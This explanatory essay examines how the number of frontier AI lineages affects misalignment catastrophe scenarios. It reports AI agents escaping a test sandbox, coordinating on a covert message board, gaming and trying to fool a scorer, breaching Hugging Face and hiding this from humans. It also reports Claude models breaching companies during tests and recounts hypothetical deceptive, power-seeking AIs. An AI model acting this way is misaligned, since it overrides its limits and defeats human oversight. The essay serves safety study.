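# How the number of independent frontier AI lineages bears on misalignment catastrophe

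## Lineages, industry structures and kinds of misalignment catastrophe

AI safety researchers study how highly capable AI systems could come to act against the interests of the people who build and use them, and some of this research concerns the structure of the AI industry. The most capable AI might come from a single developer far ahead of the rest, from a handful of developers at roughly the same level, or from so many sources that nobody can keep track of them. Forecasters disagree about which to expect. The disagreement matters for safety because the well-known accounts of an AI catastrophe assume different numbers of powerful systems, and a precaution that works against one kind of catastrophe may do little against another.

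### Basic terms

A *lineage* is a family of AI models that descend from one developer's own training, data and design choices, together with their copies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers Fable to all users and Mythos only to organisations that apply for access. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Every running copy of either product belongs to the same lineage. Models in the same lineage tend to share faults. For example, if training left a hidden goal in a model, every copy has it. Separate lineages can share faults too, for instance through a common training method, so a count of lineages may overstate how independent they are.

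An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Mild cases are common. For example, a coding model asked to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that current models mostly fail in this way. They satisfy the letter of a request, or pursue it so eagerly that they ignore common sense, but in his view their actions still relate to the request. He calls this "bounded misalignment".

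Most catastrophe scenarios depend on something worse. *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical model named Alex that understands how its developers think and how they train it. While people control Alex, it earns the most reward by always looking safe and sometimes deceiving them, because human judges make systematic errors and sometimes score a deceitful answer above an honest one. Alex's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do once people could no longer correct it.

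*Takeover* means that AI systems with goals people would not endorse end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. In an example Barak retells from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI named Sable manipulates its own training to keep its unwanted goals, smuggles out copies of itself, and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. *Misalignment catastrophe* is slightly broader and covers any lasting loss of human control, or mass death, that AI systems cause by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It does not include an attack by a terrorist who builds a weapon with an obedient model's help, however many people die.

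*Transformative capability* is enough capability to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI system that could do AI research by itself, and so design its own successor, would probably qualify. The number of leading lineages matters most when AI reaches this level, and that number may differ from today's.

### One lineage, a few, or diffuse capability

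*Industry structure* means how frontier capability is distributed when it matters. In a one-lineage world, a single family of models has that capability and everyone else is too far behind to affect what happens. In a world of a few lineages, perhaps two to six families are close enough in capability that each could check, help or fight the others. In a diffuse world, so many people and organisations have the capability that no regulator could list them all.

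Diffusion usually happens through open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and retrain the model. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Publication spreads capability to thousands of people without creating a new lineage, because the versions they retrain keep much of what the original developer put in, including faults.

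A count of lineages leaves out two things. One is the *lead*, the time the second lineage needs to reach the capability the first has now. Suppose three developers are working at the frontier. If the second is three weeks behind the first, a misaligned leader faces rivals that are nearly as capable. If the gap is three years, there may be nobody who can stop the leader, and for most purposes the world has only one lineage.

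The other is the capability that open models have reached, which can matter whatever their gap to the leader. Suppose a group of AI copies could survive without human support once it can move between computers, earn money and rent hardware. If open models can already do this, the danger exists whether the best closed model is four months or five years ahead. The lead would not remove the threat, but it would still matter for defence, since the leading developer might use its better model to hunt the copies down.

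### The simple mapping and where it comes from

A *threat configuration* is the arrangement of AI systems that causes a catastrophe. The simplest way to connect industry structures to catastrophes is to pair each structure with the threat configuration that seems to fit it.

| Industry structure | Threat configuration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage | Takeover by a single system | No rival system is strong enough to stop it |
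| A few lineages | Collusion or conflict between systems | No system can ignore the others, so they cooperate against people or fight |
| Diffuse capability | Rogue populations, or selection among many systems | Nobody can supervise every copy, and the systems that spread or compete best gain influence |

A 2021 classification sorts seven AI takeover stories by three variables. Speed is whether capabilities jump suddenly or grow step by step. Polarity is whether one system takes over (unipolar) or many do (multipolar). Alignment is what goes wrong with the goals. Developers may train for the wrong objective (outer misalignment), or the system may learn a goal other than the one it was trained on (inner misalignment). In the "brain in a box" story, one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, a scenario familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The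 other six stories come from the AI risk writers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Story | Speed | Who takes over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One system | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Fast | Several systems | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Slow | Many systems | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Many systems | Outer |
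| Production Web (Critch) | Slow | Many systems | Outer, with a cruder objective |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Many systems | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One system | Outer or inner |

In this scheme, polarity describes the end of the story and industry structure describes the situation beforehand, so the two can differ. Kokotajlo's story opens with many misaligned systems at work across the economy. One of them manages to buy more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself, and pulls ahead until it has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The story starts with many systems but ends in a single-system takeover, so the simple mapping from industry structure to polarity would give the wrong result.

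A catastrophe involving many AI systems need not involve many lineages either. In part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, systems all over society have picked up goals of their own and behave well while they are weak. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then sets off a cascade of failures, and people cannot regain control. The same cascade could happen in a world with one lineage if a single company's model ran the power grids, the banks and the hospitals. It would arguably happen more easily there, since systems with similar goals could more easily pool their resources.

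The middle row of the mapping has less support. The classification lists conflict and coordination between AI systems as a further variable but does not examine it. The closest match is Critch's flash economy, in which several systems become superintelligent within months of one another and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting. Each then maximises production in its own industry until the resources that humans need run out. For the bottom row, several of the stories involve competitive pressure across a whole economy, which is close to selection, but none is about AI copies that live outside human control from early on. Those parts of the mapping rest on other work.

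Even then, researchers did not regard the single-system story as the default. In a survey from about the same time, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 18% to part 1 of *What failure looks like* and 16% to part 2, so the two many-system stories together had about twice the weight of the single-system one. War and misuse received 26%, and other causes 25%. The survey is old, and its questions were about stories rather than industry structures, so it cannot show how the answers would have changed if respondents had known how many lineages there would be.

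Barak's essay, from July 2026, starts from a wider question: if the arrival of human-level AI goes very badly, what will have happened? He describes five overlapping families of outcomes:

- catastrophic misuse, above all through cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- catastrophic misalignment and loss of control;
- concentration of power in the hands of a few people;
- a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states;
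- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up and no single cause stands out.

Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess. Only the loss-of-control family is directly about misalignment, and both of his examples there, Sable and *AI 2027*, follow a single line of models. In *AI 2027*, each model helps to build and align the next until a badly misaligned "Agent 4" makes sure that its successor is worse. Barak finds this scenario more realistic than Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability, though he thinks it less likely than he once might have and expects warning signs on the way.

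His essay supports the mapping only indirectly, because its main spectrum runs from controlling powerful AI to distributing it. Some dangers are reasons to keep powerful AI in few hands and others are reasons to spread it widely, so a measure against one danger can worsen another. He worries in particular about safety measures that reduce competition between AI providers. This concern is close to the question of how many lineages there should be but differs from it, because a government could restrict who may use the best models without changing the number of developers.

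If Barak is right that misalignment in current models is bounded, one model can monitor another even when both come from the same lineage, because they will not conspire towards a hidden goal that neither was given. The number of lineages would then matter little for oversight. But Barak does not rule out that more capable models will scheme. If they do, two copies of one model will be a poor check on each other, and whether a second, independent lineage exists will matter a great deal.

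### The frontier in November 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together at the top in mid-November 2026, and the four highest-ranked models came from these three lineages. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 17 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model.

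The order had been different three weeks earlier. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first, when only selected users could try the model. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Carbon a narrow lead of one point over Claude Opus 5.5 and two over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta's best model was nine points behind.

Even the number of front-runners can change within months. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on AI in the second quarter of the year, counted five companies that could afford to build a cutting-edge model and judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting results for their money. Its best guess was that those two would keep trading the lead and competitors would find it very hard to catch up, though it warned against writing Google off. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis'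 *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) rated Google's new model level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a longer record of which model led in its Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 further models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

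That figure counts models, though, and when a developer's new model overtakes its old one, the lead stays within the same lineage. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the lineage led for 194 days, more than six months. Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 against 161.3 for the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far inside the margin of error. Time at the top of a ranking also differs from a lead as defined above, because a developer can stay first for half a year with a rival only weeks behind it throughout.

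Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Individual models can lag further. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, scored 152.7, slightly below what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached seven months earlier, though both scores are uncertain by several points.

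The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis overhauled its index the day before Gemini 4 Carbon came out, and a large share of the new version's tasks are secret or deliberately ambiguous. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, says that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, though the models had not changed. Tom's Hardware reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 points on the new version against Carbon's 59, which probably exaggerates the gap, since Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper line. Yet on one test of office work, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, outscored Carbon by 1678 to 1609. A general index is therefore a rough guide to when open models will reach any particular dangerous ability, such as keeping themselves running without human help.

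## When many lineages fail as one, and one lineage acts as many

### Developers, lineages, copies and groups

A forecast of how many AI systems will matter can count at least four things. Developers are the companies or governments that train frontier models, and lineages are the model families they produce. A developer usually has one lineage but could have two if it trained two models by separate methods on separate data. Copies are the instances running at a given moment, and a popular model may have a huge number of them. Groups are sets of AI systems whose goals are close enough that they would work for the same outcome without undercutting one another.

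The number of lineages and the number of groups can be very different. Suppose two developers each run a million copies of their own model. If all the copies want the same outcome and can recognise this in each other, there are two lineages but only one group. If every copy cares only about its own user's instructions, and the users are rivals, there may be thousands of groups inside each lineage.

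Threat configurations depend on the number of groups. Takeover by a single system requires one group that no other can stop, and it matters little whether that group is one program or a million copies. Collusion turns two lineages into one group for as long as they cooperate. Conflict requires two groups with incompatible aims, and both could come from the same lineage. Rogue copies that compete for computing power are separate groups even if their weights are identical. Forecasters mostly count developers or lineages because they can observe them, whereas nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals. For assessing these threats, the number of lineages is mainly evidence about the number of groups.

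One proposed definition of polarity calls a world multipolar if serious conflict between its AI systems is a real possibility, and unipolar if it is not. The alternative calls a world multipolar whenever its AI systems have noticeably different values. The United States has about 330 million people with different values, yet it normally counts as a single actor in world affairs. AI systems with different values could likewise agree on a common government. Their world would then be unipolar under the first definition but still multipolar under the second.

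The person who proposed the conflict definition also expected the outcome to count as unipolar under it. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that either one AI or set of copies would be well ahead of the rest, or the systems that mattered would be too similar for cooperation between them to fail badly.

The conflict definition suits questions about war between AI systems better than questions about oversight, which depend on whether any system would break with the others. One group might report another's plans to humans even if the two never fight, as people who hear of a coup sometimes inform on the plotters.

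### Why AI systems might turn out alike

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that advanced AI systems will probably be *homogeneous*, meaning all aligned or misaligned to about the same degree, however many organisations run them. His argument is largely about cost. Training the first advanced system will take far more computing power than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a competitor. Some, such as a government that does not want to depend on another state's AI, will train their own anyway, but a failed training run would be so expensive that they will probably copy the method that worked the first time. Developers will then use the first system to help build the next, which is likely to inherit its faults. Smaller and more reckless developers will eventually catch up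 with the first system, but he expects the frontier to have moved far beyond them by then.

The claim about buying access has held up only partly. Many organisations rent models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each still train their own. The claim about copying methods looks stronger, since all three build large language models and refine them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

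If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely coexist, so people will rarely be able to use a trustworthy lineage to restrain an untrustworthy one. He also expects less warning. If a lone misaligned system expects its developer to replace it with one that has different goals, it might act early and fail. In a homogeneous world, the replacement would probably have similar goals, so all the systems could wait until success was nearly certain.

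Critics have asked what the systems would have in common. Two models can share a learning algorithm and still differ in the data developers use to adapt them to particular jobs, and this last stage may decide whether they are aligned. Hubinger replies that once a system is general enough to do all the jobs, adapting it only specifies which job people want done, and that whether it really tries to do that job or pursues something else will already be settled. Critics also doubt that all misaligned systems would hide well enough to avoid giving a warning. A system might try to deceive people before it was competent to do so, and get caught.

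Another objection is that similar systems can want different things, because some preferences refer to whoever holds them. Two identical copies may compete if each wants a high score for *itself*. Hubinger accepts that AI systems will have some preferences like this, at least when they serve users who have them, but he expects less conflict than among humans. If the objection holds, homogeneity would make it more likely that every lineage is misaligned but would not make the lineages act as one group.

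### One lineage, hundreds of cooperating agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, a model must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

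Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of these went on to take part in the attack. The agents made the board by leaving notes for each other in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

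The agents on the board soon formed something like an organisation. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then handed out work to hundreds of others. Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though they still sometimes came into conflict. At least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

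Nearly all of this effort went into cheating on the test. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. Much of their later work was an attempt to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

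Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
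| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the general picture fits their other evidence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the account suggests a plan to take power from humans. They also understood that they were breaking the rules. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

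Each agent had its own task to pass, which could have set the copies against each other. In practice their interests mostly coincided, because a general method of cheating would have helped all of them. Some agents also gave up their own chances by ending their runs early, or risked destroying the program they needed, so that others could learn from the result. Many of these agents already expected the scorer to fail them, so they had little to lose. But other agents persuaded at least one with a large remaining budget to try an experiment of this kind, and the investigators did not notice agents free-riding on each other's work. This is some evidence that copies can act as one group when their individual aims differ slightly, but it tells us little about what they would do if only one of them could succeed.

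Training probably encouraged the cooperation. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. Its review of earlier training runs found that agents had occasionally invented their own communication channels and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. During one of those runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more frequent.

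The incident involved one developer, one lineage, two models, tens of thousands of copies and a group of about 700. Most copies never joined the board, so neither the number of lineages nor the number of copies would have predicted the size of the group. Agents were more likely to take part when their task was hard and when OpenAI let them work on it for longer. Of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack, over 90% took part.

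The group's members did not all have to run at the same time. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal OpenAI model found security keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software service. This model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI says it had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

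The agents did not all behave the same way. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But no agent told a human what was happening, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

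This bears on Barak's view that models with bounded misalignment can monitor each other even within a lineage. The misalignment here was bounded in his sense, since almost everything the agents did related to the test, yet they covered for one another by carrying on. However, they had not been assigned to monitor each other. OpenAI later ran some of the transcripts through the system from its coding product, in which a second model reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A copy working on the same impossible task may be a poor check, but a model with the separate job of reviewing does much better.

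The investigation had a version of this problem. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no specific sign that Sol was lying to them but could not rule it out.

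### Similar breaches at several developers

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that some of their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

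Several AI lineages may go wrong in the same way because they have similar goals. They may also do so through *common-cause failure*, in which one flaw makes several supposedly independent things fail together. For example, a flood will stop two backup generators if both are in the same basement. AI lineages could share a flaw that comes from their training methods, their data, a supplier or the way developers test them.

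A supplier is an obvious candidate for a common cause. All three of Anthropic's incidents took place in, or in connection with, a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, each working on a different exercise. A fault in Irregular's environment would explain how all three models reached the internet. It would also make the incidents weaker evidence about Claude than three incidents in unrelated environments would be. The same applies to any breach at another developer that happened in Irregular's environment.

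The attack on Hugging Face cannot be traced to Irregular, though, because OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. But OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in a similar way. Both switched off some of the protections they use in their products so that they could measure how well their models could hack. Anthropic says its models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it usually adds to prevent misuse. A model that is trying hard to break into something, with fewer protections than usual, will sometimes find a way out of an environment that people wrongly believe is sealed. That could happen with any sufficiently capable lineage, whatever its goals.

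The reasoning behind the breaches also differed. All three Claude models wrongly assumed that they were still inside a simulation, whereas OpenAI's agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. Better information might have stopped the Claude models, but it would have done less to stop OpenAI's agents.

Even the timing of the disclosures is a poor guide to how closely the failures were linked. They came nine days apart because one company's announcement prompted another to look for incidents of its own, while Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April. Lowenstein Sandler warned at the time that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures from Meta and Google make a pattern more plausible, but mainly one in how developers contain their tests. None of the breaches required models from different lineages to communicate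 or share a goal.

### Correlated errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how often different models make the same mistakes, comparing more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same provider, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both the provider and the architecture differed.

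Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackled a difficulty with such comparisons. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

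Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, for an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they agree on 90%, the similarity is 0.087 ÷ 0.187, or about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect similarities that don't show in the final answers.

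Using this measure, the researchers found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. When a weaker model labelled data to train a stronger one, the stronger model gained more if the two had different knowledge.

All this weakens the case for using one lineage to check another. If a Google model and an OpenAI model overlook the same flaw in a piece of code, having one review the other's code adds little, even if both are perfectly aligned.

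Correlated errors are much weaker evidence of correlated goals. Most of these tests use questions with a right answer, and a model can get one wrong because it lacks a fact or because its training data contained a common misconception. Models can share these problems without sharing goals. Some of the agreement may not even reflect model errors, because two very capable models will both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer when the answer key is mistaken. Inferring different goals from uncorrelated errors is no safer, since two models with different gaps in their knowledge could still have picked up the same unwanted goal. A test of shared goals would have to compare what models choose when they understand the options equally well.

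### Traits passed on through training data

An experiment on how preferences spread bears more directly on goals. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any that did not fit the format and trained a "student" model on the rest. The numbers had no visible connection with owls, but the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time after this training, up from 12% before.

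The researchers then used a teacher they had made misaligned by training it to write insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed to the two models starting training from the same initial weights. They also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move it further from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

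Shared starting weights therefore matter more than product names when counting independent systems. If a developer retrains an open model on data from another version of the same model, the retrained model may pick up a trait that nobody can see in the data. A developer that starts from its own random weights would largely avoid this, even if it trained on a rival's output, though its model could still learn habits that the rival's text openly displays.

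## One lineage: takeover by a single system

In the best-known account of an AI takeover, one system becomes so capable that nobody can stop it. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The most capable system is misaligned in a way that gives it a reason to seek power.
2. Its developer does not find the fault, or finds it and fails to correct it.
3. No other AI system is capable enough to oppose it.
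4. Its advantage is large enough to overcome human institutions such as governments and armies.
5. It judges that an attempt is worth the risk.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the main source for the last three premises. KatjaGrace (2014) summarised the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7* for an online reading group. Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and so dictate the future. A project that used such an advantage could form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

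In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that length is rarely enough for the leader to conquer its rivals. But if AI progress accelerates, a project that starts its rapid growth slightly after the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, outlines how Bostrom thinks a takeover might go. Researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself, until it does most of that work and its abilities grow explosively. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first so that they cannot resist. Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking,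 technological research and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The system might not need all six at the start, since one that was good enough at AI research could give itself the others.

The other main source is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from his time at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some skills that bring power, such as science or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help them. Carlsmith gave a rough probability to each step of his argument.

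| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems and afford to | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that will seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than systems that will not | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
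| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, or about 10% if one assumes the first two steps. Carlsmith stressed how unstable these numbers were (his low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%). In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's odds cover takeover by any number of systems, not just one. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless beside humans even though no single human rules the world. His argument therefore doesn't require that a system have no rivals. If he is right, a single lineage makes one route to catastrophe easier, but catastrophe could also happen with several lineages.

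### A fault that the developer misses

Carlsmith argues that an AI system that plans well, misaligned or not, will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. He gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps.

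However, nobody was trying to discourage this, as the developer of a real product would. Training might also produce a system that wants the wrong thing but never considers seizing power to get it. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and plans cleverly to send all the power to one town, yet never thinks of stopping people from switching it off. He accepts that such a system is possible but suspects it would be hard to produce, because it would understand how power could help it and would have to keep ignoring this in situations its training never covered. Barak thinks that even the bad behaviour of current models relates to what they were asked to do, which suggests that they are closer to the grid system than to Bostrom's seed AI.

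One objection to the second premise, that the developer misses the fault, is that there would be warning signs. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that if progress is gradual, people should see milder versions of the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same alarming way. Carlsmith agrees that warnings are likely but doubts they will be enough. A developer that punishes a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would catch. More capable models can also better predict what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer while the fault remains.

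An experiment that Carlsmith cites shows how a test can fail even without any intent to cheat. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms reproduced, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test so that they could not recognise it, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, and some of them passed. These organisms could not plan, and a system that understood the test and wanted to pass it would presumably do better.

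### What a monopolist gains

Neither of these premises depends on how many developers there are. A company with no competitors can still train a bad goal into a system and run tests that fail to detect it.

A single developer may have a better chance of getting safety right, though. Safety work takes time away from capability work, and Carlsmith describes a race in which one developer cuts its safety work to keep its position, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and the first then feels pressure to cut more. A monopolist can delay a release by a year and still be first. It can also accept a less capable model if the safest training method produces one. Fewer people need to be careful, too, whereas among many developers some will probably be overconfident or care too little about harm to others.

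How much this helps depends on how much damage the competition was doing. Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies also gain from being first, yet they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability prevent it. The monopolist also has to know it has no rivals for this to help. If it wrongly believes a foreign project is three months behind, it will feel the same pressure as if the project were real.

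Even a laboratory with no rivals could be tempted to use a system it distrusts. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people, which will design vaccines and cancer drugs in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, it would be very hard to refuse the chimpanzees' help, even if only one laboratory had them and everybody suspected that they would seize power given the chance.

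A large part of the case for centralising AI development is that it would avoid a race between developers. But it would also remove rival systems that might have opposed a misaligned leading system.

### No system able to oppose it

Having only one lineage strengthens this premise more than any other. If a second lineage were close behind and aligned, people could use it to inspect the leading system's work, defend computer networks or help fight back. Without one, they have only weaker systems and the leading system itself.

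That may still be a lot, because Carlsmith expects defences to be much better by the time such systems operate than they were in 2021. They would include specialised AI tools and more general systems that people have got to behave well in at least some settings. The developer would probably also have its previous model, although a model from the same lineage might share the fault.

Copies of the leader might also fail to act as one group. KatjaGrace points out that the copies could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage if they served different organisations, as she says usually happens with a new technology. A takeover by one lineage therefore requires enough of its copies to put a common aim ahead of their users' instructions. The agents' cooperation in the July attack on Hugging Face makes this easier to believe, but they were all working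 for the same developer on similar tasks. Copies serving rival companies would have less in common.

### Overcoming human institutions

People control the armies, the factories and the power stations, and the system runs on hardware that its developer can switch off. Why would intelligence be enough to overcome these advantages?

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom assumes his conclusion. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants are cleverer than mice but do not rule them.

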